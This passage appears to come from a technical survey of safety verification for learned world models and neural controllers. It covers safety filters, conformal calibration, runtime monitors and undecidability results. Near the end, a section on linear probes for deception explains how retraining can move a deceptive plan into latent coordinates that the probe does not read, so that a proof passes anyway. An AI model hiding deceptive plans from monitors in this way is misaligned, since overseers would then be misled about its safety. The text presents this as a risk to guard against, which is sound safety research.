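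Wu and colleagues also tried to carry the guarantee over to the physical quadrotor with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, but the attempt failed because of prediction error. Their controller kept a margin of 0.36 in the condition for vertical clearance, which was based on the range of errors in 99.5% of the recorded cases. The worst prediction error near the gate was 2.46, which could reduce the value of that condition by about 2.7. The margins for the other two barriers were also too small. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the error to wide swings of the load at the edge of the training data, where their linear latent model fits poorly.

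## Statistical safety filters and runtime checks where no proof exists

For robots that act from camera images, engineers rarely have a proven bound on the world model's prediction error, so they can't extend a proof about its latent states to the physical system. Instead, they train a safety filter and measure how often it fails. Some methods add a theorem, but it only bounds a probability. For example, the filter may be proven to accept at most 5% of unsafe actions, provided those actions come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

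### A safety value computed in imagination

A filter has to recognise danger before the failure happens. The classifier $\ell$ of Nakamura and colleagues is negative only at latent states where something has already gone wrong, so they also train a value function $V$ that should be negative wherever failure has become unavoidable. For deterministic latent dynamics $f_z$, it has to satisfy

$$V(z) = \min\{\, \ell(z),\ \max_a V(f_z(z,a)) \,\}$$

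This is a fixed-point equation, because $V$ appears on both sides. Suppose $\ell = 2$ while a robot holds a glass, $\ell = 1$ while the glass is falling, and $\ell = -1$ once it is broken. A broken glass stays broken, so $V = -1$ in that state. Every action leads from "falling" to "broken", so $V = -1$ for the falling glass too, although it hasn't broken yet. While the robot holds the glass, it can keep holding it, so $V = 2$.

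The filter also needs a backup policy, which picks the action with the highest $V$ at the next state. The filter works like the shield of Zhu and colleagues, except that it accepts an action if $V$ is above a threshold at the predicted next state, rather than if that state lies in a proven invariant. Nakamura and colleagues train $V$ and the backup policy on imagined rollouts, so the robot doesn't have to fail during this stage. However, the world model's training data must include failures, or the model can't predict them. For a task with an open bag of sweets, the data included 150 demonstrations in which some spilled.

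### Why the learned value is not an inductive invariant

If $V$ solved the equation exactly, the states with $V \ge 0$ would form an inductive invariant of the latent model under the backup policy, provided they included the starting states. $V$ would never exceed $\ell$, so none of these states would be forbidden. The backup policy would never move to a state with a lower value, so it would never leave the set.

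The equation that Nakamura and colleagues actually solve has a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\{\, \ell(z),\ \max_a V(f_z(z,a)) \,\}$$

The discount gives the equation a single solution. Without it, any value between $-1$ and 2 would satisfy the equation for the robot holding the glass. But the discount also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 at every state before a failure and $-1$ at the failure itself. If the robot is certain to fail in $k$ steps, then $V = 1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive from $k = 69$ onwards, so even the exact solution classifies a robot as safe when it is certain to fail in 69 steps. The set $V \ge 0$ is then not closed, because one step later $V$ is negative. With the discount factor of 0.9999 that Kim and colleagues use, this happens at about 6,900 steps instead.

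The network also solves the equation only approximately. Training reduces the mismatch between the two sides at sampled latent states, but small mismatches can add up. If the mismatch is 0.01 at each step, the backup policy could let $V$ fall from 0.4 to 0 in 40 steps. To rule this out, a verifier would have to check every latent state, and each one has 544 numbers in Nakamura and colleagues' simulated driving task and 98,304 on their real robot. They write that their implementation lacks formal assurances because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function may combine. Even a perfect value function would not remove the fiber defect.

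### How often the filters failed

In the driving task, a car moving at constant speed must steer to avoid a circular obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues tested the latent backup policy from 250 starting states where an exact controller can avoid the obstacle. The policy, which used images and the car's heading, succeeded from 240 of them. The same learning method with the true state succeeded from 246, so some failures come from learning $V$ rather than from using images.

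In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. It toppled at least one in 36% of 50 runs without the filter and in 20% with it. On a real arm, a policy trained to lift an open bag of sweets from the wrong end spilled some in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single sweet. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate with the filter extends from about 11% to 52%.

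The filter also prevented spills from bags of a different colour, but not from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer than the ones in the training data. Gaps in the data can also make the filter too cautious. When the car's world model was trained on data with no right turns, the filter treated states that required one as unsafe.

### Setting a threshold from held-out failures

Nakamura and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand. Conformal calibration, which *AnySafe* uses to mark out its forbidden set, can instead set the filter's threshold from examples and limit the share of unsafe actions that get through. Suppose the filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses the action if the score is at least $\tau$. The engineer collects $n$ unsafe actions that played no part in training, sorts their scores from smallest to largest, and chooses a permitted miss rate $\delta$.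 The threshold $\tau$ is the score at position

$$k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$$

With 99 held-out unsafe actions and a 5% level, $k$ is $0.05 \times 100 = 5$. If the five lowest scores are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.22, and the filter would accept four of the 99 unsafe actions.

The proof is by counting. A new unsafe action brings the number of scores to 100, and its score is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It falls below the fifth smallest calibration score only if it is one of the five lowest of the 100, which has a probability of 5%. This argument doesn't depend on how the network computes the score, so the guarantee holds even if the network scores actions badly. In that case, the threshold is so low that the filter also refuses most safe actions.

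The claim that every rank is equally likely rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 scores has the same probability. This is true if the engineer finishes training first and then draws all 100 actions independently from one distribution. It can fail in several ways:

- Neighbouring frames from one run look alike, so 99 frames from a single spill are worth little more than one example. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* therefore takes one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded episodes, which puts the threshold for a 2% level at the 11th smallest score.
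- The robot meets something new, such as a stiffer bag.
- A planner searches for actions that the filter accepts. If the filter independently misses 5% of unsafe actions and the planner tries 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. By chance, one set of 99 actions may contain few low scores, which makes the threshold too high. If the scores vary continuously, the filter's true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points across sets, and about one set in ten gives a filter that misses more than 8% of unsafe actions. With 999 actions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points.

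### Risk that adds up over a run

As before, a small risk at each step adds up. If it is 1% and independent, only about 37% of runs survive 100 steps.

The risk per step is the calibrated miss rate, which is the fraction of unsafe proposals that the filter accepts, multiplied by the fraction of the policy's proposals that are unsafe. If 17% of proposals are unsafe and the filter accepts 2% of those, the risk is 0.34% per step, and about 71% of runs complete 100 steps without the filter accepting an unsafe proposal. This calculation assumes that the proposals keep resembling the calibration data, but each intervention by the filter changes which states the robot visits next.

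### Calibrating a model that lacks information

Calibrating a safety filter can make up for missing information only by making the filter reject more actions. Kim and colleagues tested this with a robot tilting an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A camera can show a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. They compared a camera-only world model with one that also used a touch sensor on the gripper. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. The model with touch made this mistake once.

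They then calibrated both filters on the 50 spills at a 12% level, which makes the threshold the sixth smallest predicted probability of a spill. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In new trials with a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill rice 7 times out of 50, close to the intended 12%. With an empty bottle, when pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%.

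A filter can also learn the wrong behaviour when it lacks information. In one simulation, a vehicle overheats if it stays too long on a hot area, but the camera image shows the damage only after the vehicle has left. A filter that received only camera images learned to keep the vehicle on the hot area, which kept the damage from showing but did not prevent the overheating. A filter that also received infrared images drove the vehicle away in time.

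Kim and colleagues propose a test that engineers can run before deployment to estimate what fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. In their earlier task with a pan of melting wax, colour images removed about 22% of this uncertainty and infrared images about 80%. Classification accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 97%, because a classifier can score well by calling nearly everything safe when failures are rare.

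### How many safe actions an encoder forces a filter to refuse

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* introduces a measure called overlap, which needs only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. It sorts latent states into 100 groups by similarity and actions into nine, and each combination of a latent group and an action group is a cell. Overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe action.

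Suppose cell A holds six safe actions, cell B holds three safe and one unsafe, and cell C holds one safe and four unsafe. Four of the ten safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action in the data must refuse cells B and C, including their four safe actions. It can accept cell A, so the lowest possible share of refused safe actions is 40%.

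The overlap depends on the size of the cells, so it is useful for comparing encoders only at the same resolution. For the best encoder in the paper, it fell from about 53% with 50 latent groups to 37% with 200, and it would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell. A trained classifier can do better than the overlap suggests, because it can treat actions in the same cell differently.

The paper compares three filter designs in the maze with the randomly placed block, where the filter makes the ball brake whenever it rejects an action. Its theorem about these filters includes a small inductive argument. A state is recoverable if the ball can brake to rest from it without touching anything. One step of braking from a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, so the ball stays in the recoverable set whenever the filter rejects an action. The ball can leave the set only if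 the filter accepts an unsafe action, so the probability of leaving in one step is at most $\delta$.

All three filters in the table use a 2% level:

| Role of the safety labels | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Accepted when the block is the danger | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
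| Help to train the world model | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Train a separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first filter meets its 2% target overall but misses 15% of the dangers that the block causes, because its latent state doesn't record where the block is. The guarantee only limits the average miss rate over all unsafe actions, so a low rate for common dangers such as walls can offset a high rate for a rarer one. To limit the miss rate for a particular danger, an engineer has to calibrate separately on examples of that danger.

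Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of all episodes and the block in 11%. The filter with the separate encoder reduced these collision rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters reduced wall contacts even further, but they left the planner stuck short of the goal in over 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal. The theorem doesn't cover these planner runs, because the calibration data came from random actions. The comparison also used only one environment and one world model.

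### Calibrated error sets for a whole plan

A method in Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, extends the guarantee from one step to a plan of $T$ steps. The planner works from camera images and a learned latent model:

1. Compare predicted and actual next latent states on held-out recordings.
2. Use conformal calibration to put an ellipsoid around each prediction, large enough to contain the true next latent state with probability at least $1 - \delta/T$.
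3. Propagate the ellipsoids through the plan, together with feedback that corrects deviations. This gives a tube, which is a set of possible latent states for each step.
4. Choose a plan whose whole tube passes a calibrated safety classifier and stays in the region that the recordings cover.

The chance that the prediction error leaves its ellipsoid at least once in $T$ steps is at most $T \times \delta/T = \delta$, even if the errors are not independent. The number of calibration transitions needed grows with the horizon. For $\delta = 10\%$ and 10 steps, each step may have a 1% risk, which requires at least 99 transitions, while 1,000 steps require at least 9,999. For an unlimited run, each step's share of the risk would be zero and the ellipsoids would be infinitely large, so this method can't replace an inductive invariant for an agent that runs indefinitely.

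The theorem covers only whether the latent states stay in the tube. Its $\delta$ does not include the risk that the safety classifier labels a latent state safe when it encodes a violation. The theorem also assumes that the prediction errors under the planner are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues try to make this plausible by recording randomised runs with varied starts and goals. The tubes use a linear approximation of the network around the plan, and that approximation must be accurate for the deviations that occur.

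In simulation, the method kept a robot's gripper below a height limit in 94% of 35 trials, compared with 31% for the planner without tubes. It kept a rope away from an obstacle in all 35 trials, compared with 69% without tubes. In the same two tasks, Nath and colleagues' implementation of a latent safety filter succeeded in 0% and 37% of trials. On a third task, with a limit on a joint angle, all three methods were always safe. Even 35 trials without a violation show only that the true failure rate is below about 8%, with 95% confidence. Nath and colleagues also tested the planner on a real robot, but without its safety constraints.

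### Uncertainty estimates that fall while errors grow

Another common safeguard is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and distrust the prediction when they disagree. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this check can fail over long rollouts in Dreamer-style world models. They trained five such predictors on each of four simulated control tasks and ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. They measured the true error by running the same actions in the simulator and comparing the body positions.

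When rollouts began in unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the body positions kept growing. When they began in familiar states, the disagreement stayed low even though errors still accumulated. Berger and colleagues suggest that the model pulls its rollouts towards regions of latent space that were well covered in training. They call the evidence for this qualitative, since it comes from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts.

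Such a pull toward the training data would hide the error. For example, suppose the real state stays at 4, far from the training data near 0, but the model halves its state at each step. Five predictors multiply the state by factors between 0.45 and 0.55, so their first predictions differ by up to 0.4. After five steps, the imagined state is 0.125 and predictions from it differ by at most 0.0125, even though the error has grown to 3.875.

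The imagined rollouts also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. A safety value computed from such rollouts could be too optimistic for the same reason, although Berger and colleagues did not test one. When they corrected the latent state with a new observation at every step, predictions from familiar states stayed accurate. Disagreement is therefore better for checking the next step than for judging whether a long imagined rollout is trustworthy.

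### Checking a certificate along the run

If an engineer has a neural barrier function but can't verify it everywhere, a monitor can check it only where the system is about to go. With 100 grid points per coordinate, a grid over six coordinates has $10^{12}$ points, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100. The monitor doesn't know the path in advance, so it has to check a region around it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do this in three steps:

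1. Observe the current state and compute a region that contains every state the system can reach within a lookahead time, for any control within known limits.
2. If the region doesn't touch the forbidden set, continue.
3. If it does, check the barrier conditions along the part of the barrier's boundary that lies in the region. If a condition fails, warn the system so that it can switch to a fail-safe.

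The lookahead must allow for the time the check takes. Suppose the monitor observes the state every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 3 seconds. A check that starts now may take 0.1 seconds, and its result must remain valid for another 0.1 seconds until the next check finishes, so the region must cover 3.2 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every check finishes on time, a positive result means the barrier conditions hold along the current run for at least the next 3 seconds.

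The monitor was tested in a simulation, with six state variables, of one satellite approaching another. Full verification of one eight-layer barrier function had not finished after two hours, while the monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. For a 16-layer barrier function that had failed full verification, the monitor gave a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. A faulty barrier function can therefore pass every check on a run that never comes near the fault.

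A positive result covers only the current run and only up to the lookahead time. In the earlier example, an integer starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step, and 1,000 is forbidden. A monitor that looks ten steps ahead finds nothing wrong until the integer reaches 980. That warning comes in time if the fail-safe can stop the system within ten steps. If it needs twenty, the integer will reach 1,000, and an attempt at an inductive proof would have revealed the problem before the system started.

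The satellite monitor has the exact state and a formula for the dynamics. For a world model that works from images, the region would also have to contain every latent state that prediction error could produce. If the bound on that error comes from conformal calibration, each result holds only with some probability, and the risk again adds up over the run.

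## What inductive proof cannot settle for learned components

A proof attempt can fail because the verifier is too slow or its bounds are too loose, and better tools may fix that. Other obstacles would remain even with perfect tools. A safe system may have no invariant that anyone can write down in a usable form, a forbidden configuration may have no definition, and an agent may change after the proof.

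### Safe systems without a simple invariant

Every safe system has an inductive invariant, because its reachable states form one. Padon, Immerman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants* that tools instead look for an invariant in a particular language, such as linear inequalities, which may not be able to describe the reachable states.

*Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* (Shoham, 2018) shows how this happens with a short program that takes a positive whole number $x$. One loop runs $x$ times and adds $x$ to $y_1$ each time. A second loop runs $2x$ times and adds $x$ to $y_2$ each time. Both sums start at 0, so they end at $x^2$ and $2x^2$. The claim is that $y_2 = 2y_1$ at the end.

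Suppose a candidate consists of finitely many pieces, each described by linear inequalities. There are infinitely many possible values of $x$, so some piece must contain the states that two different even values produce at the end of the first loop. Say these values are 2 and 4. Then $y_1$ is 4 in the first state and 16 in the second, and the second loop has 4 and 8 additions left, respectively. Because linear inequalities describe the piece, it also contains the midpoint of these two states, where $x = 3$, $y_1 = 10$ and 6 additions are left. No run reaches this state, because $3^2$ is 9. From there the second loop gives $y_2 = 18$, but the claim requires 20. The candidate therefore contains a state that leads to a failure, so it can't be inductive.

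Any other pair of even values gives the same contradiction, so the program has no linear invariant, but it does have a quadratic one. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ count the additions left in each loop, then $y_1 + xz_1 = x^2$ and $y_2 + xz_2 = 2x^2$ hold throughout.

Shoham then runs a counter machine alongside this program. A counter machine is a simple computer with two counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. The combined system stops when the machine does, and it is safe whether or not the machine stops. If the machine stops after $k$ steps, the program makes at most $k$ additions when $x$ is large. After $t$ additions, $y_1 = tx$, which is linear because $t is a fixed number, so a linear invariant exists. If the machine never stops, no linear invariant exists. Whether a counter machine stops is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. Therefore no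 algorithm can always tell whether a linear invariant exists, even for systems already known to be safe.

The choice of language can also make it easier to decide whether an invariant exists. For programs that handle linked lists, Padon and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide this when invariants can only make statements about all elements, even though safety itself is undecidable for these programs. If the language also allows statements that some element exists, finding an invariant becomes undecidable, although checking a given one remains decidable. A finite pool of conditions, like the one Houdini prunes, avoids the problem because a tool can try every combination. Padon and colleagues add that a definite "no invariant in this language" is useful in practice, since the systems researchers they worked with were willing to change a program when given a clear explanation.

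### A neural network that runs any program

The same difficulty arises when the step is a small neural network. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) builds a network that carries out one instruction of a counter machine each time it runs. Its state is $(p, c_0, c_1)$, where $p$ is the current program line and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the counters.

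We can see how this works by writing the instructions as formulas. For an instruction on line $\ell$, we need a number $a$ that is 1 when $p = \ell$ and 0 at every other line. Three ReLUs are enough:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(p-\ell+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(p-\ell) + \text{ReLU}(p-\ell-1)$$

The instructions then become:

- **Raise the counter:** $c_0' = c_0 + a$ and $p' = p + a$.
- **Lower the counter, if it is above 0:** $c_0' = \text{ReLU}(c_0 - a)$ and $p' = p + a$.
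- **Jump to line $m$ if the counter is 0:** $p' = p + a + (m - \ell - 1)\,\text{ReLU}(a - c_0)$.

Schilling and Zimmermann run one such block in parallel for every line of the program. Only the block for the current line changes anything, and the last layer combines the results. The network reaches the line "stop" exactly when the program stops. Safety is therefore undecidable for networks that feed their output back as input. This holds even with whole-number weights, three inputs and outputs, six hidden layers and a single starting state.

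Undecidability only rules out a single algorithm that works for every network, and many of these networks are still easy to verify. One example is the program that increments $c_0$ on line 0, jumps from line 1 to line 3 if $c_0 = 0$, jumps from line 2 to line 0 if $c_1 = 0$, and stops on line 3. Both counters start at 0. The set where $p$ is 0, 1 or 2, $c_1$ is 0, and $c_0$ is at least 0 (at least 1 on line 1) is an inductive invariant that excludes line 3, so the program never stops.

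It also means that no practical language of invariants can cover every safe network of this kind. Running an unsafe network long enough will reveal the failure. If every safe network had an invariant made of finitely many pieces, each defined by linear inequalities with rational coefficients, a program could alternate between running the network and checking the next set on an endless list of such candidates. One of the two would eventually succeed, so the program would decide safety for every network of this kind, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any family of sets that a computer can list and check.

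Jacoby and colleagues give undecidability as a reason for restricting their search to fixed templates. The undecidability theorems concern arbitrary networks, but engineers can choose which network to deploy. If they cannot prove one controller safe, they can train another that is easier to verify.

### Exact arithmetic and finite memory

Confining a latent state to a box does not necessarily make the problem easier than in that construction, whose counters can grow without limit. Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved this in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991). They built a recurrent network from fewer than 100,000 units, each with an output between 0 and 1, that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Whether a given unit ever outputs 1 is undecidable. They reduced the number of units to about 1,000 in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992),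 and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that networks of width four are enough.

The 1991 network fits an unlimited counter into a bounded number by using more and more digits. It stores the count $s$ as $q = 1 - 2^{-s}$, which in binary is a point followed by $s$ ones:

- To add 1, it replaces $q$ with $q/2 + 1/2$.
- To subtract 1, it replaces $q$ with $2q - 1$.
- To test for zero, it computes $2q$ and caps the result at 1, which gives 0 for an empty counter and 1 for any other.

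This works only with unlimited precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the 25th addition should give $1 - 2^{-25}$, which rounds to 1. Each subtraction then gives $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, so the counter never returns to zero.

Real hardware stores a fixed number of bits, so a deployed network has finitely many states. A recurrent network with $D$ memory numbers of $k$ bits each is a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states (*Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, 2025). In principle, the marking procedure that turned "not 5" into "even" would therefore decide safety for any such network. But the world model in Nakamura and colleagues' simulated driving task has 544 latent numbers. At 32 bits each, they give $2^{17{,}408}$ states, or about $10^{5{,}240}$, which is too many for any computer to carry out the procedure.

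### The worst case for a single step

Checking a candidate invariant with linear boundaries is decidable, but for a ReLU network it is NP-complete. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) reviews why.

The proof of hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. The condition "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", with each letter equal to 0 or 1, becomes

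$$1 - \text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

ReLUs can encode the condition "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" as a value that is 0 when $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $c$ is 1, and 1 in every other case. For a puzzle with $n$ such conditions, one more ReLU adds the results and subtracts $n-1$, so its output is 1 only if all the conditions hold. Extra units ensure that inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a false solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

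Alsmann and colleagues prove that the check is still NP-complete in low-precision arithmetic, where the weights and calculations use a fixed number of bits. If an engineer rounds a network to a chosen precision after training and states the claim about individual bits, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder. They attribute the added difficulty to the richer language for claims rather than to the rounding.

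For attention-based models, even a question about a single evaluation can be undecidable, because the input may have any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a chosen output. In exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always answer this. In fixed-width arithmetic, the question is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, so some cases take at least exponential time. Limiting the input length also makes it decidable, and the problem is NP-complete if its size is measured by the length itself. Engineers therefore have good reason to fix the maximum context of an attention-based world model before they try to prove anything about it.

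*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that exact probabilistic verification is #P-hard even for one time step, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the inputs that make a Boolean formula true. Proving that the probability of failure is below some $p$ requires only an upper bound, so it may avoid the exact calculation.

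### The gap in size

Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. Zhou and Tripakis's largest controller, with about 1.05 million weights and biases, took under two seconds to verify. The main obstacle for current world models is therefore the limited size of the problems that tools can handle.

The largest versions of Dreamer have hundreds of millions of parameters. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 world model that researchers have used to plan robot movements, has 1.2 billion, and Google DeepMind's Genie had 11 billion in 2024. Genie is about 10,000 times as large as the verified controller.

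The number of coordinates in the state matters even more. The verified controller takes only two as input, while the state in Nakamura and colleagues' simulated task has 544. Cutting each of those in half would give more than $10^{163}$ pieces. The proofs in this field that cover many more state variables, such as those for lines of vehicles and networks of oscillators, rely on identical parts or on dynamics that preserve order, and ordinary training gives a world model neither property.

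No one has proved that this gap must remain, but the networks people want to verify are getting larger as the tools improve. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that made learned robot policies useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

### Forbidden states that nobody can define

A faster verifier wouldn't help if nobody can say which states are forbidden. "The agent is on the stairs" at least has a clear physical meaning, but there is no agreed way to define "the agent represents a plan to deceive its operator" in terms of a network's activations (the numbers its units compute). Researchers disagree about what counts as a plan, and a plan might be spread over many units or several time steps.

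One substitute is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from activations. A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot z + b$ and classifies the state as deceptive when the score is positive. As with the classifier for spilled sweets, a successful proof would show only that no reachable state has a positive score.

To conclude that the agent never plans to deceive, we also need to know that the score is positive in every state where it has such a plan. No one can prove this without defining such a plan, and tests provide only limited evidence. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set the threshold so that their probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. It caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They consider this promising for monitoring but not enough for a robust defence. A proof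 that such a probe never fires would not rule out the kinds of deception that the probe misses.

Training labels for deception are also less reliable than labels for spilled sweets, which a person can check by looking at the table. To get examples of deception, researchers often instruct a model to deceive or give it a role to play. A probe may then learn to detect the instruction or the role rather than the deception, and an agent that deceives for other reasons might not produce the same activations.

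Retraining an agent until the proof passes can also move a forbidden state to where the probe doesn't read it. Suppose an agent stores a deceptive plan in the latent coordinate $z_1$, which the probe reads. The proof fails, so the engineer retrains the agent until it passes. The agent may have lost the plan, or it may now store it in $z_2$, and the proof passes in either case. Keeping some probes and tests out of this repair loop is safer, because training then can't adapt the agent to them.

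It's often better to define the forbidden set by what the agent does. If the agent reports an account balance, the state can include the reported number and the number in the bank's record, and the forbidden set contains every state where the two differ. If a program compares them before sending the report, we can prove, without reading any activations, that the system stays out of this set. The proof covers only false balances, and each further kind of deception needs its own condition. A probe is still useful alongside such rules. The surrounding program can hold an action for review whenever the probe's score is positive, and we can prove that it always does so, but we can only estimate statistically how much deception this catches.

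### Proofs after a weight update

A proof covers one step relation, and changing the network's weights changes that relation. The halving memory unit, $m' = \text{ReLU}(m/2 + x)$ with inputs up to 3, has the inductive invariant "at most 6". If fine-tuning changes the factor from 0.5 to 0.51, an input of 3 takes a memory of 6 to 6.06, and the invariant fails.

The old candidate may still be useful. "At most 7" still holds after this update because $0.51 \times 7 + 3 = 6.57$, and it holds for any factor from 0 to $4/7$, or about 0.57. A candidate still holds after any update that changes the network's output by no more than the margin, which was 0.14 for the rotating system's disc. Conditions 1 and 3 need a new check only if the update also changed the encoder or decoder, because the starting and forbidden states may then have moved to other parts of the latent space.

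Tools exist for both kinds of reuse. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) bounds the difference between two similar networks directly by tracking it through the layers, which gives much tighter results than bounding each network separately. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) saves the way the verifier split the old problem and starts the new proof from there, which was roughly two to four times as fast as starting again on the paper's benchmarks. Both tools address a single evaluation of a network, which is what condition 2 requires, but neither establishes that a large update preserves an invariant.

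If an agent learns while it is deployed, its weights change during the run and so belong in the state, which adds a million coordinates for a network with a million weights. A proof can instead treat the weights as a disturbance with fixed limits. If the learning rule keeps the factor of the memory unit between 0 and 0.57, the bound "at most 7" holds for every run, even if the factor changes at each step. In a wide network, such limits have to be very tight because small changes in many weights add up. If a unit has 1,024 inputs of size 1 and each weight may move by 0.001, its sum can shift by about 1.

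A third option is to check each update before the agent may use it. Delgrange builds on safe policy improvement, which keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as a baseline under all of them. The method needs a lot of data and so far works mainly for small problems whose states one can list. Extending it to deep networks has produced theorems but, according to Delgrange, no practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

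Learning can also undermine the evidence that the world model is accurate. Delgrange notes that current estimates of a model's error usually assume fixed data or a fully explored set of states. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot trains mostly in the main corridor and later discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. The proof about the model remains valid, but the error estimate no longer covers the places the robot visits. He suggests updating the estimate as the robot moves and having the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data.

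### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of this kind to become the main basis for trusting powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to that model. People could write this world model as a program, perhaps with help from an AI, instead of using the agent's own latent model.

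The case for this approach is that a very capable system might pass every test and still behave differently once deployed, while a proof covers every situation the model allows. An untrusted AI can even write the proof, as long as a reliable program checks it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such proofs can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to reality only to the extent that the symbols match it. He thinks the most serious threats involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which are far too complex to model in the necessary detail and whose starting conditions no one could measure completely. He also doubts that more advanced AI will soon remove these obstacles.

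Supporters accept that the guarantee is relative to a model, but they don't think the model has to be detailed. An over-approximation can leave most of the world unspecified. For instance, the proof for the robot with the distance sensor needs only a 1-metre limit on the sensor's error, not a theory of how the sensor works. A monitor can also watch for events that the model rules out and switch to a simple fallback if one occurs.

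This answers part of Dickson's objection. A wide enough range can replace a detailed prediction, but someone still has to know that the range includes every dangerous event, and no finite set of measurements can confirm that. A very wide range may make the proof impossible, as it did when the robot's sensor could return any reading. A monitor helps only if it can observe the problem and the fallback works in time.

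The objection is much weaker for claims about software. When a program enforces a spending limit, the forbidden state is a number in its own records, so the symbols in the proof describe it almost directly. The objection is strongest for claims such as "this agent will never cause serious harm", for which we have neither an adequate model nor a precise specification. Most robots fall between these cases. A proof for a robot can be worthwhile if engineers can support its assumptions with measurements, and it should then count as one part of the evidence for safety.

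In his 2026 programme, Delgrange partly agrees with the critics. He considers training an agent first and verifying it afterwards unsatisfactory, and he says that the assumptions behind current methods fail in open-ended settings. He proposes that the agent repeatedly compare its world model with reality and adjust its guarantees. If a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model that writes the world model would revise both the world model and the task, and a verifier would check the result before the robot continued. Nobody has yet demonstrated the complete loop.

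The UK government has also funded the idea. In 2024, its Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would use mathematical models and proofs to check other AI systems in specific areas such as energy grids.
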